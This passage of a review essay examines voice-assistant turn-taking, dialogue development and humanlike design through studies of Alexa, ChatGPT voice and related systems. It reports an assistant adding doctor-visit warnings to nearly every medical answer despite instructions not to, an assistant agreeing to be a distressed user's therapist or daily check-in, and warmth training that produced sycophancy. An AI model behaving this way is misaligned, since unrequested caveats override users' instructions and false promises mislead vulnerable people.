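The robot may speak after half a second if the predictions indicate that the user has finished, but otherwise it can wait for up to three seconds. It also drafts replies while the user is still talking and replaces them if the sentence changes direction, much as people seem to do.

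The predictions also help with interruptions. If a user starts to talk over the robot and the program predicts that they will still be talking a second later, the robot stops at the end of a word. If the program predicts that the user will speak only briefly, they are probably saying "yeah", and the robot carries on. A silence threshold cannot distinguish these cases because it detects only whether there is speech.

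Thirty-nine native English speakers, aged 20 to 73, discussed ethical dilemmas with the robot for seven minutes while it used this system and seven minutes while it used an ordinary silence threshold. The robot, a head with an animated face, asked questions such as whether to tell the truth if it might hurt someone. Participants then listened to the recordings and marked where they felt the robot had not let them speak.

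| | Predictive system | Silence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Median response time | 1.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Mean response time | 1.5 s | 2.2 s |
| Robot turns that interrupted the user | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Participants who preferred it | 27 | 9 |

The other three participants had no preference. People rated the predictive version as more fluent and humanlike, easier to interrupt, less likely to interrupt them, and less effort to talk to. But their ratings of whether the robot was slow to respond did not differ reliably between the two versions, although the predictive version's median reply came 1.2 seconds sooner.

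Skantze and Irfan suggest that participants did not mind the slower robot because it was leading the conversation, and a pause before the next question seems natural. The difference in delay was also much smaller than the 2.5-second steps that Maslych and colleagues used, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in a group of 39. The improvement in fluency did not depend on people noticing faster replies. When participants explained their preferences, 14 complained that the threshold version gave them less time to speak or made them rush, and six found its interruptions stressful.

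The two versions differed in more than prediction, however. The threshold version could not be interrupted and showed a red light when it was not listening. Participants were told beforehand that they should speak to it only when the light was off, but that they could talk to the predictive version as they would to a human. Those instructions may well have made the predictive version seem more humanlike before it had said anything. Some participants liked the red light because it helped them pace the conversation, and a few found being interrupted more natural.

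The two experiments suggest that people judge an assistant more harshly for cutting them off than for replying a second or two late, at least when they have something to think about. A designer who has to use a silence threshold should probably make it longer for conversation than for commands.

### Which products still wait for silence

ChatGPT Voice stopped depending on a silence threshold when it moved to GPT-Live. OpenAI says GPT-Live waits when a user pauses to think and stays quiet if asked to. But OpenAI kept the older Advanced Voice Mode, which relies on silence to take turns, partly because GPT-Live could not handle video or screen sharing at release, so users who wanted those features then still had to use the older mode.

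Other companies' products based on GPT-Live may also take turns in the older way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, the model can report when turns begin and end, for developers who want to keep building around turns. In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, a test of simultaneous listening and speaking, with large gains in turn timing.

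Google has emphasized speed, at least in its advertising. On December 2, 2026, it released Gemini 4 Live in the Gemini app and in Search, with response times less than a third of its predecessor's (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*). In Google's tests, the model starts speaking in 0.39 seconds (iClarified, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation*). That is about twice the typical gap between speakers in human conversation and about a quarter of the shortest delay that Maslych and colleagues could produce a year earlier.

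A model that starts speaking quickly may still start at the wrong moment. The response time a company measures may also be shorter than the gap a user hears, because of the kind of lag that He and colleagues found with GPT-Live. TechRadar's *Gemini Live just got a major upgrade* reports that Gemini Live can now handle interruptions, but this does not show that it can tell an objection from an "uh huh", since an assistant can stop whenever it picks up a voice.

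An assistant that listens all the time also has more opportunities to speak, and it can say "mhmm" too often. The day after GPT-Live's release, a Chinese commentary in 钛媒体, *OpenAI的新语音模型，先把用户烦到了* ("OpenAI's new voice model has begun by annoying its users"), argued that voice assistants need to learn to keep quiet as well as to talk. First-day reactions are weak evidence of how people feel after a month.

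### When any remark can set it off

People also have to manage an assistant's timing when they are talking to somebody else. Rudaz and colleagues studied this using video recordings of two systems. In 2022, visitors to a French museum talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot with scripted replies. In 2025, people in Brittany used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on a phone while playing cards or reading the newspaper. ChatGPT was far better at producing replies, but both systems apparently waited for silence before speaking.

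In each setting, people acted as though anything they said aloud might make the machine talk. Rudaz and colleagues call this the "omnirelevance" of speech, because the machine treats all speech it detects as addressed to it and needing an answer.

At the museum, a man named Tom in the transcript leaned towards Pepper and spoke loudly and clearly, then turned to his companion, Ana, and lowered his voice. Ana murmured that the robot was not very smart, too quietly for it to react. Saying goodbye took three attempts. Pepper twice asked whether Tom had to leave, then responded to his final "salut", which means both hello and goodbye in French, by saying hello. He and Ana then ignored it and walked out.

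The card players had to be more careful. Cédric, a beginner, was holding the phone and asking ChatGPT how to play. When he asked how many cards each player should get, his friend Guillaume held up three fingers and mouthed "trois". ChatGPT recommended ten. Guillaume shook his head and mouthed "trois" again. When Cédric told ChatGPT that his friend preferred three, it said three was perfect to start with, and another player laughed almost inaudibly.

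These players hid their conversation to keep the microphone from picking it up, not to spare anyone's feelings. They gestured freely although the phone had a camera, because gestures did not make ChatGPT speak. Pepper did not hear well, so people could usually leave it out of a conversation by turning away and speaking softly. The phone picked up speech much better, which made ChatGPT harder to leave out, so the players whispered, mouthed words and used their hands.

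The third case is Emma, who had never used a voice assistant. Macular degeneration has destroyed her central vision, and she wanted ChatGPT to read her a newspaper article through the phone's camera. Whenever it told her what it was about to do or paused between sentences, she said something like "oui", "d'accord" or "voilà", as people do to show that they are listening. Five times, ChatGPT began its next sentence and broke off after a few words. It often then responded to her remark, for instance with "exactement!", before continuing.

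Emma's backchannels, which people normally use to encourage a speaker to continue, made ChatGPT stop reading. One whispered "oui" did not interrupt it, presumably because it was too quiet for the software to detect. After the fifth interruption, Emma clicked her tongue and twisted her mouth, as people do when they have made a slip. She gave no more backchannels for the remaining several minutes, and ChatGPT read without stopping.

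Emma had solved the problem by responding less while she listened. Some people in the 2019 comparison had also adapted their speech to Siri and Alexa. Her case shows how a user can learn to do this within minutes from the assistant's timing alone, even when a language model gives fluent replies.

Rudaz and colleagues analyse three episodes in detail and are careful not to generalise from them. One of the authors was among the card players, and everyone knew about the research, which may partly explain the quiet asides. The study can show that people do these things, but not how often.

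GPT-Live should remove Emma's difficulty, since it does not have to treat each "oui" as a complete turn. The card players' difficulty is partly different, because an assistant that detects exactly when Guillaume has finished speaking must still determine whether he was talking to it. OpenAI says that GPT-Live is better at focusing on the user's voice when other people are talking nearby, which would help in a café. But at a card table, the person holding the phone may speak to the assistant in one sentence and to a friend in the next.

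### Fast replies from people and from machines

In 2019, participants who compared Siri and Alexa with a person often praised the assistants' speed, but some also called them disengaged. Between people, speed and engagement tend to go together. Meyer suggests that a fast reply feels good because it indicates that the other person is paying attention and understands.

A person's quick reply can indicate attention because it is hard to produce without listening. Planning even one word takes over half a second, so somebody who gives a fitting answer after 200 milliseconds must have been following the sentence before it ended. An assistant that waits for silence before replying is fast because the silence it requires is short and its computer is powerful. It would reply just as promptly to half a sentence, or to a remark meant for someone else, and users who have experienced this have good reason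 not to treat its speed as a sign of attention.

People also vary their timing with what they have to say. A friend who instantly answers "Should I leave my job?" may seem not to have thought about it, while two seconds of silence suggest that they are taking the question seriously. A long gap after "Could you help me move on Saturday?" suggests reluctance. The gaps of a silence-based assistant depend mostly on its threshold and processing time, so they convey neither thought nor reluctance. An assistant that answers every question after the same interval may sound mechanical.

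Research on typed chatbots is consistent with this. In the studies that Maslych and colleagues review, people prefer a short delay to none because it seems more realistic. This preference may not carry over to speech, where users wait in silence, without a screen to look at. The whole explanation also combines findings from separate studies of people and machines. To test it directly, researchers would have to play the same replies with the same gaps to all listeners, telling some that the replies came from a person and others that they came from an assistant.

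Some newer systems do use what the user is saying to reply faster. Skantze and Irfan's robot could reply quickly partly because it had predicted the end of the user's sentence and drafted an answer. A well-timed "mhmm" is weaker evidence that a system has processed the user's words. Skantze and Irfan note that Voice Activity Projection, which has no access to a transcript, could also choose suitable moments for a robot to give backchannels like this. An assistant could then say "mhmm" at the right moments in a story without processing the words, as a bored person sometimes does.

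## Whether a dialogue can develop beyond question and answer

A well-timed "mhmm" encourages someone to keep talking, but eventually the listener has to say something that moves the conversation forward. In 2019 people complained that Siri's and Alexa's answers ended the conversation, and better timing alone would not have changed that.

A dialogue develops when each turn takes up the one before it, either speaker can open a topic, and both can still draw on what they said earlier. Dubberly and Pangaro similarly define conversation as a progression of exchanges that changes everyone taking part. Mahmood and colleagues work from this definition and conclude that a truly conversational assistant must handle follow-ups, retain the history of the conversation and generate new knowledge as the conversation goes on. Their list doesn't require the assistant to open topics, so an assistant could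 satisfy it even if the user chose every topic.

### Turns that come in pairs

Many turns in a conversation come in pairs, which conversation analysts call adjacency pairs. A question calls for an answer, a request for agreement or refusal, and a greeting for another greeting. After the first half, people expect the second, so silence after a question seems like a missing answer.

A pair can be complete ("What's the time?", "Ten past four"), but people often extend it. They may add something before it, as when someone asks "Are you busy on Saturday?" before requesting help with moving house. They may insert another pair in the middle, as when a waiter responds to an order for coffee with "Large or small?" and the order stays open until the customer answers. They may also add something afterwards. Someone told "Ten past four" might reply "Already?", which may lead to an explanation of why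 the afternoon has gone so quickly.

A command-based assistant could handle some exchanges inserted before its answer, such as asking what time to set an alarm for. It had much more trouble with follow-ups to the answer, because they often make sense only to a partner that remembers the earlier turns.

### One remark to three partners

Suppose that someone cooking dinner says, "My sister's coming to stay on Friday."

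A command-based assistant will probably reply that it can't help with that. If its designers foresaw such remarks, it may offer to add the visit to a calendar, and the exchange ends when the user says yes or no. If the user later asked what to cook "for her", they would have to explain the situation again.

An assistant with a language model might say, "How lovely! You could plan a few meals and look up some local events. Would you like some ideas?" If the user mentions that the sister doesn't eat fish, the assistant can leave fish out of its suggestions. It responds to the remark and can use what was said earlier, but it treats the user's news as a task to help with.

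A friend might ask, "Is that the one with the dog?" The user may answer that the dog died in the spring, and the conversation moves to the dog. Or the friend may say that her own brother hasn't visited for two years, which introduces a topic the user did not choose.

A language model could also ask about the dog if it had a record of one. Whether the dialogue develops depends on what the assistant then does with the person's answer, so a single good reply can't show it.

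### Alexa at the dinner table

Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues, in *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), recorded five households using an Amazon Echo for a month. A second device saved the minute before anyone said "Alexa" and at least a minute afterwards, so the recordings include the talk around each of the 883 requests.

The published extracts record one family, the Kents (not their real name), at dinner on Mother's Day. Susan, the mother, wanted to play a game in which players identify songs from their opening seconds. While she was trying to start it, her son objected, her husband Carl reminded him what day it was, and both parents told the boy to eat his vegetables. When the daughter, Emma, tried the request, Carl used the pause of about a second that people left after "Alexa" to ask whether they had the right name for the game.

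The family extended one another's turns in the usual ways, but Alexa contributed little. After one request, Alexa was silent for five seconds, and Emma remarked that "she" didn't like that. Later, Susan told Alexa to "set us a family quiz". Alexa apologised that it couldn't find the answer to the question it had heard, although Susan hadn't asked one. Emma and her brother tried almost the same words and got similar apologies. When Carl finally said "enable family quiz", Alexa asked whether he meant something called "Neil Family Quiz", and Susan shouted "YES!"

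That last question was an insertion like the waiter's, and it worked. The family could tell from the apologies that a request had failed, but not how to change it, so each new attempt was largely a guess.

Porcheron and colleagues question whether "conversational" is the right word for such devices. They describe Alexa's speech as "output" that people fit into their own conversation, and they do not treat Alexa as a participant. The Kents had owned the Echo for only about a week, and a few extracts can't show how often such trouble occurred. But the description fits the command-based Alexa well, since there was plenty of conversation at the table and hardly any of it was with Alexa.

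### Follow-ups to a language model

When Mahmood and colleagues connected ChatGPT to Alexa in 2023, people could build on an earlier exchange without restating it. After hearing a list of evening activities in Edinburgh, one participant asked, "Where can I explore the ghost activity?" and the assistant suggested ghost tours. Most of the factual questions and answers led to follow-up questions like this.

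The assistant could handle them because the researchers' software stored the conversation and resent it to ChatGPT with every request, so the model did not have to retain anything between replies.

The conversation history also helped the assistant cope with mishearings. One participant asked about the Makars Mash Bar, which the speech recogniser turned into "makers Nascar", but the assistant still described the right restaurant. In 307 cases Alexa caught only part of what someone said, interrupted them or transcribed their words wrongly, but ChatGPT misunderstood what the person wanted in only 58 of these.

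Participants couldn't see this history, however, so it wasn't common ground, and they did not always trust it. The Alexa program crashed 21 times, and although the software kept the conversation, some people started the whole task again. One participant had asked only where to get dinner, but after a crash asked where to get dinner near the National Museum of Scotland. Another repeated some symptoms because it "wasn't clear" that the assistant had recognised them.

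The conversation history did not stop the assistant from repeating itself either. It attached a warning to nearly every medical answer, even though the researchers had instructed it not to. One participant complained that it spent "half of the time" recommending a doctor. Another thought it had forgotten what it had already said, although the text ChatGPT received included the earlier warnings. A friend who had just told someone to see a doctor would not normally repeat the advice.

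### Who moves the conversation on

Most of these exchanges were still questions and answers, partly because two of the three tasks were about getting information. The third, a debate about whether universities should have their own police forces, came closer to a developing dialogue. Mahmood and colleagues counted 73 exchanges in which participants challenged the assistant, 69 in which they asked for more information or its views, and 18 in which they agreed with it. One participant who had worried about crime conceded that better support for existing security staff was "worth it to try".

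The assistant could not make a similar concession, because it was instructed to oppose whatever the participant believed. It was also instructed to end each turn with a question, and it reliably did, with questions such as "What are your thoughts on these alternatives?" These questions kept the debate going, and some raised new aspects of the subject. But Dubberly and Pangaro define a conversation as an exchange that changes both sides, and here only the participant was free to change their mind.

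The small talk that covered delays was much more limited. When the assistant asked one participant how their day was going, the participant said "Good", and the assistant replied "Thanks for sharing" before starting a 59-second answer about local food. Participants often answered such questions fully, and one stayed in character as a patient who was too sick to have plans. The assistant gave a stock acknowledgement and returned to the original request.

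Participants also found ChatGPT's answers wordy, even though the researchers had asked it to stay under 100 words, and one said they would forget the key information. Listeners can't skim speech, and when a reply makes six points, they have to remember them all or respond to only one.

Participants did make-believe tasks in a laboratory with GPT-3.5, and they started every conversation. Current models follow instructions about length much better, but greater capability does not determine who chooses the topics or what happens to the user's answers.

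### Fluency in the 2026 interviews

For *Beyond Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 49 people talk to three versions of a voice assistant while planning a trip, making up a story or having their fortune told. In interviews afterwards, participants said they enjoyed exchanges when the assistant understood them, replied promptly and stayed coherent. One called the storytelling assistant "actually interactive". Generic or predictable answers annoyed participants, and one said the fortune teller gave "generic responses".

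Forty of the 49 participants ranked the same version of the assistant best. It was warm, had a clear voice, corrected misunderstandings and replied without added delay. It also had the tightest limit on the length of its replies. The other two versions were flat or irritable, waited an extra 4.5 or 9 seconds, and spoke through background noise. Because all these features varied together, many participants may simply have preferred an assistant that worked, and the rankings don't measure how much they valued a developing dialogue.

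The interviewer was itself a voice assistant that asked four fixed questions and no follow-ups. This kept the interviews consistent, but when someone said "actually interactive", nobody could ask what they meant. Follow-up questions might have revealed what participants understood by a good conversation.

Ma and colleagues also found that people used a more varied vocabulary in the interactions they rated highly. Perhaps they had more to say when they didn't have to keep repeating a request. However, the measure divides the number of different words by the total, and this ratio tends to fall as people talk for longer. The badly rated interactions lasted longer, so their length may explain part of the difference.

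### Talking German to a classmate and to an AI

*What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The same people did similar tasks with a person and with a speech-to-speech system. The participants were 78 university students of German in Belgium and the United States. Each partner had only one of two versions of a haunted house, so they had to talk to find the differences, such as a ghost in another place or a missing object.

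Every student did this once with a classmate and once with OpenAI's gpt-realtime, using different rooms of the house. Some students began with the classmate and others with the AI. Before each dialogue, the students described one version of the rooms on their own. The researchers told the AI to speak informally, keep to one or two sentences, leave time for the student and avoid too much praise.

| Average | With the AI | With a classmate |
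|---|---|---|
| Length of the dialogue | 608 s | 764 s |
| Student's turns | 22.2 | 66.5 |
| Words in a student's turn | 18.0 | 12.1 |
| Length of a student's turn | 10.8 s | 7.7 s |
| Student's share of the time | 37% | 48% |
| Student's delay before replying | 0.61 s | 0.32 s |
| Pauses as a share of the student's turns | 12% | 15% |

All these differences were statistically significant, and the last three were in the same direction at all four universities. Dividing the average number of turns by the average length gives about 2.2 student turns a minute with the AI and 5.2 with a classmate. Multiplying the length by the student's share gives about 3 minutes 45 seconds of speech with the AI and a little over six minutes with a classmate.

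Scheinberg and colleagues describe the dialogue with the AI as "supported monologue". The students spoke in longer stretches with fewer pauses, but there was much less back and forth. Despite its instructions, the AI consistently took up more of the conversation than human partners did.

The 48 per cent figure shows that the human dialogues contained little silence, but it doesn't show whether each pair shared the time equally. Both students in each human pair were participants, so their shares could not average more than half unless they talked over each other a lot. A pair in which one student spoke for 80 per cent of the time and the other for 16 would also average 48. The 37 per cent figure is more informative, because only one side of those dialogues was a student.

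The slower replies to the AI may also have several explanations. Its turns were longer and contained more information, which takes time to process, especially in a foreign language. Human partners met face to face or on Zoom and could usually see each other, while students could only hear the AI. Scheinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may also have affected the timing. The AI treated 200 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn, so some students may have lost their turn when they paused. This would make their remaining turns look more fluent.

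The task also encouraged the AI to talk at length. The AI had made too many mistakes when given the pictures, so the researchers gave it written descriptions of the rooms in English instead. A student looking at a picture has to search for details and ask about them, whereas a partner with a complete description can recite it.

Language learners may behave differently from people speaking their first language because they have to plan grammar as well as content. A patient partner that doesn't compete for the next turn may suit them. After the study, 67 per cent of those who completed the surveys said they had liked talking to the AI. Students who paused less within their turns were more satisfied, but their share of the speaking time made no reliable difference, so people can evidently enjoy a conversation in which they have less room to speak.

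### Taking up words and taking up a point

The students also reused some of their partners' language. The AI introduced about 80 new words per dialogue, compared with 36 from a classmate. After Scheinberg and colleagues adjusted for this difference and for how much the students said, the type of partner had no reliable effect on how many words the students adopted. However, students were more likely to use a grammatical pattern, such as "mit" with the right case, soon after the AI had used it than soon after a classmate had, even when the comparison covered equal numbers of patterns from each partner.

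This is uptake in a narrow sense, because a student can borrow "mit dem Hund" from the AI's last sentence without responding to what it said about the dog. The AI's complete, regular sentences seem to have been easier to borrow from than a classmate's fragments, which is useful in a German lesson. But the study measured only what students took from their partners, so it doesn't show how well the AI took up what the students said.

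The AI was an August 2025 model that waited for silence before speaking. A full-duplex system such as GPT-Live might produce faster exchanges, but the user would not necessarily do a larger share of the talking, since that also depends on how much the system says in each turn.

### Follow-up questions between strangers

In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, West, Huston and colleagues (2025) defined a follow-up question as one that conveys the listener's wish to learn more about, understand or clarify something the speaker said. They also counted "verbal validation", which includes paraphrasing what someone said or offering support. "Mhmm" alone didn't count, and neither did "me too" if the listener then turned the conversation to themselves.

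In the first study, 300 students each talked for ten minutes with a trained assistant they had never met, answering increasingly personal questions from a stack of cards. Students who asked more follow-up questions tended to reply faster, and so did their partners. The partners also reported a stronger sense of shared warmth and of being "in sync". The association was modest, with ratings about 0.22 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of follow-up questions. Validation had a somewhat stronger association, at 0.33.

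The students' own sense of connection was not related to how many follow-up questions they asked or how much validation they gave. Any benefit of listening apparently went to the person being listened to. The researchers observed how much people listened but did not assign them to listen more or less, so a pleasant partner may have both drawn out more questions and given higher ratings.

Counting a listener's questions doesn't show whether they build on what the speaker has said. In the transcripts, the good listeners often recalled specific details and returned to earlier parts of the conversation, with questions such as "What happened after you told her what was on your mind?" A listener has to follow and remember the story to ask that, and the question gives the speaker a reason to continue.

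In the second study, an experimenter pretended to be waiting for a computer password and made small talk with each of 348 adults for up to five minutes. As in the first study, partners replied faster to people who asked more follow-up questions, but they did not report a stronger connection. Validation was still associated with a stronger connection. West and colleagues suggest that people making small talk may sometimes ask questions out of politeness or to avoid an awkward silence.

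A slower reply to an assistant doesn't by itself show that the dialogue is poor. Students in the first study took about 1.0 second to reply on average, compared with 0.43 seconds in the small talk. Scheinberg and colleagues' German learners took 0.61 seconds with the AI, so they replied faster than the students in the first study, who were speaking their native language but having a much more intimate conversation. The tasks and measurements differed too much for an exact comparison, but personal questions give people something to think about.

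### When every answer ends with a question

Language-model assistants can easily produce questions, and a designer can require one at the end of every turn, but many of these would not count as follow-up questions by West and colleagues' definition. "What are your thoughts on these alternatives?" asks for a reaction to the assistant's own argument, and "Would you like some ideas?" offers a service. Neither asks for more about what the user has said, and either could follow a wide range of remarks.

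A question that refers to the user's words is better than one that doesn't, but it may still not develop the dialogue. Gomez and colleagues' virtual counsellor always asked relevant follow-up questions, but it seemed warmer when it also acknowledged the feeling behind an answer, which is close to what West and colleagues call validation. Although the two studies differ in almost every other respect, both suggest that a listener's response to an answer matters at least as much as the next question.

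An assistant that automatically asks a question at every turn can make the exchange more one-sided, because it always chooses the direction. A user who wants to change the subject first has to ignore the question, which is awkward with a person and may also feel awkward with a machine. Friends often make a remark without adding a question, and the other person can respond to it or let it drop.

Designers can fix some of these faults fairly easily by shortening replies, dropping the compulsory question and showing users what the assistant has retained. It is harder to make the assistant use the user's answers. None of these studies compared assistants that differed only in whether they used the answers to their own questions, so the effect on how people judge an assistant is unknown. But the difference would be obvious in the conversation about the sister. If the assistant asked about her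 dog, heard that it had died in the spring, and then suggested three restaurants for Friday, the dialogue would not have developed, even though the question was a good one.

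## Whether assistants should be made more like human partners

An assistant that asked about the sister's dog and responded fittingly to the news of its death would behave more like a friend. Designers could aim for that and treat every difference between an assistant and a person as a fault to correct. Or they could treat talking with a machine as a different activity, in which some of the differences are harmless and a few are useful.

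### The argument for closing the gap

1. People judge assistants by the standards of human conversation.
2. Assistants fall short of those standards.
3. People would be better off if assistants met them.
4. Designers should therefore make assistants more like human partners.

The complaints about Siri and Alexa show that assistants fell short in 2019, but the people who made them had a human partner for comparison. In *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) provide better evidence that people apply human standards unprompted. Between November 2014 and February 2015, they interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now (then Google's assistant) or Microsoft's Cortana, without a human partner for comparison. Users with little technical knowledge began with full, natural sentences, as they would with a person, and shortened them when that failed.

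It is harder to show that people would be better off with more human assistants. A cash machine is much less sociable than a bank clerk, but few customers want it to make conversation. Kadambi and colleagues did find that a warmer chatbot was less frustrating and somewhat more trusted, which supports the case for making assistants more human. However, people do not always prefer to talk to the most human-sounding voice. Making an assistant more human in one respect but not in others may also mislead people.

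### What Siri's jokes promised

Luger and Sellen reported that all but one of their participants began by playing with the assistant, for instance by trying phrases that set off a scripted joke. The jokes drew people in, but they also made the software seem more socially intelligent than it was. One woman whose requests Siri often failed to understand said "she nailed the jokes though". Another participant gave Siri the benefit of the doubt before concluding "no, you're always going to be rubbish". After an important task failed a few times, people often gave up on it and used the assistant only for simple jobs such as reminders.

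The five people who used Google Now had more accurate expectations. It was essentially a voice search with little personality, and none of them described it as humanlike. Its plain manner may have protected them from disappointment. However, two of the five also used Siri, and technically minded people were more forgiving of any assistant, so the difference may be partly due to the kind of people who chose Google Now.

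Much of what disappointed these users has since changed. One man asked Siri about the day's weather and then about tomorrow's, and Siri offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". A language model handles that follow-up easily. The problem was that the assistants' humanlike manner didn't match their ability, and designers can fix this by improving the ability as well as by toning down the manner.

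The mismatch can return wherever it is easier to make an assistant friendly than competent. The Star's *Welcome to your job interview. Your interviewer is AI* (2025) describes an applicant whose AI interviewer had a friendly tone but could not answer most of her questions about the job. She said the conversation "felt hollow" and hung up before the end.

### The argument for separate norms

1. People talk to machines for other purposes than they talk to one another, and they do so as owners or customers, not as equals.
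2. The right norms for a conversation depend on its purposes and on who is taking part.
3. Talk with a machine should therefore have norms of its own.

Clark and colleagues reached this conclusion from their interviews about good conversation, and called for "a new genre of conversation, with its own rules, norms and expectations". They suggested that talk with strangers and acquaintances may be a good starting point, and compared talk with assistants to a service encounter at a front desk. The customer asks for something, perhaps answers a question or two, and leaves, and the clerk can be pleasant without either expecting a friendship.

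One of their participants wanted "new parameters" for talking with machines, partly because they doubted that human conversation could be reproduced ("I don't think we can replicate it"). That doubt now looks wrong, since Tavus's Griffin can often pass for a person in a short call. The case for new parameters now has to rest on the claim that imitating human conversation is undesirable.

The premise about purposes is also questionable, since people may have kept to tasks only because assistants could do little else. Designing norms around tasks such as setting timers would keep people using assistants in this limited way.

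Separate norms also have a drawback, because users have to learn them. The woman who learned not to say "oui" while ChatGPT read to her was following one that is hardly worth preserving. Short turns and well-timed replies suit human memory and hearing whether the speaker is a person or an assistant.

The two arguments conflict less than they appear to. Telephone calls have their own norms, such as saying who is calling, but callers still take turns much as they do face to face. An assistant could likewise say that it is a machine and never claim to have had human experiences, while still waiting for people to finish speaking.

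### A doctor, an encyclopedia, an adviser and a calculator

Researchers can test part of this disagreement by giving the same kind of assistant a human or a non-human role. Desai, Dubiel and Leiva (2024) did so with 240 participants in *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces*. They presented a health assistant as a doctor and as a health encyclopedia, and a finance assistant as a financial adviser and as a calculator. People found the doctor more enjoyable and likeable than the encyclopedia, but their perceptions of the adviser and the calculator did not differ significantly.

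Each topic had only one pair of roles, so the result may have more to do with doctors and encyclopedias than with health. The doctor role also has the most potential to mislead, because people may give extra weight to advice from a "doctor" that has no medical training. Desai and colleagues warn that human roles can lead users to misplace their trust.

Participants were also much more willing to adopt the non-human versions when the researchers did not tell them about the metaphor. Perhaps people don't mind an assistant that answers like an encyclopedia, but are put off when it is described as one.

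### Job interviews with a person or an AI

An entry-level job interview is close to a front-desk encounter, since both sides know its purpose and expect it to end. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a study of such interviews with a recruitment firm in the Philippines. Of 70,884 applications for customer service jobs, the 67,056 eligible ones were randomly assigned to an AI interviewer (40,103), a human interviewer (13,557) or a choice between the two (13,396). The AI was a cascade that spoke by telephone, followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, and disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

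Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI, including 82 per cent of those applying remotely and 69 per cent of those who came to a recruitment office. The AI called remote applicants who did not respond to the invitation, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, which may have influenced some of them to choose it. But in the offices a recruiter asked applicants to choose, and most still chose the AI.

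These applicants chose before being interviewed, so they can't have picked the AI because they enjoyed its interview. Convenience is a more likely reason, as the AI could interview them at any time, including immediately. Among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65 per cent still chose it. Applicants may also have expected a fairer and more standard interview, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* Those who chose the AI had lower test scores on average. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, a follow-up by Jabarian and Reshidi treats the choice as strategic, with applicants considering how they expect each kind of interviewer to affect their evaluation.

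Afterwards, applicants rated the AI interviews as significantly less natural than the human ones, but not significantly more stressful, less comfortable or less fair. They were about equally likely to recommend the firm (8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one). However, only 14 per cent of the people invited to the survey completed it, and the 5 per cent of applicants who ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI may have been less inclined to respond. The AI had technical difficulties in 7 per cent of cases.

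These ratings complicate the argument for closing the gap, because applicants noticed that the AI was less natural and apparently did not mind much. Some departures from ordinary conversation may have helped them. Applicants gave fewer backchannels and asked fewer questions in AI interviews, and in human interviews, applicants who did more of either tended to get fewer job offers. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.7 per cent received offers, compared with 8.7 per cent of those assigned to a human. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI's advantage to interviews that were more consistent but still responded to the individual applicant.

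The difference in offers may also have other causes. Recruiters conducted the human interviews they assessed, but they assessed the AI's interviews only from recordings and transcripts. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the firm after the study ended. An applicant who asks fewer questions may get the job but learn less about it. Consistency helps a recruiter compare thousands of people, but it would have little value in an evening chat.

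### When a distressed user asks for a companion

An assistant's warmth, and the harm it can do, both matter more when the user is in distress. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-realtime with 38 scripts covering nine conditions, such as depression, bereavement and risk of suicide. In each script, a synthetic voice played a user who began with practical questions and gradually confided more. At the seventh and last turn, the user asked the assistant for an ongoing presence ("check in on me every day") or a professional role ("be my therapist"). The researchers ran every script twice, once with spoken replies and once with written ones, which gave 532 replies.

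The model accepted the last request in 22 of the 38 scripts (58 per cent) when the conversation was spoken and in 24 (63 per cent) when it was written. The difference is not statistically significant. The model accepted more often in writing mainly in the scripts about self-harm and suicide, but there were only eight of those.

The spoken replies to that request were shorter, faster, lower in pitch and quieter than those at the start of the conversation, and they did not sound warmer. The words of acceptance may therefore matter more than the voice, although two listeners who rated 30 clips heard warmth in particular phrases, especially in the conversations about bereavement.

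The model's wording grew warmer throughout, but acceptance stayed near zero until the sixth turn and jumped when the user asked. The experiment therefore does not show that warmth caused the model to accept, despite the paper's title. Without a version in which the user asks at the first turn, we can't tell how much the user's earlier confidences contributed. Another language model scored the replies, which often hedged or suggested other sources of help. No real users took part, so the results concern risky behaviour by the model, not harm to anyone. The behaviour is still worrying because a person who hears "yes" to a daily check-in may count on it, and an assistant that only answers when spoken to cannot keep that promise.

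An experiment by Ibrahim and others (2025), which Kim and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence of the drawbacks of warmth. Training text models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more likely to go along with users who were distressed or held false beliefs. A friend may also soften the truth for someone who is upset, but people who ask an assistant about a symptom need a correct answer.

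### Four weeks with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice

MIT and OpenAI tested the effects of longer use in a randomised trial, first reported by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. A third typed, and the rest used Advanced Voice Mode, which was set up to be either professional and emotionally distant or more expressive and responsive. The researchers also varied whether participants discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

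The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that both voices were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, and that these advantages faded with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. Those comparisons adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot. But the type of chatbot affected how long people used it: average daily use was 4.35 minutes for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. Comparing people with equal use therefore loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

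*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the revised version of the paper, reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions. This replaces the earlier headline finding, so the trial is not good evidence that an engaging voice protects people from loneliness or makes them dependent.

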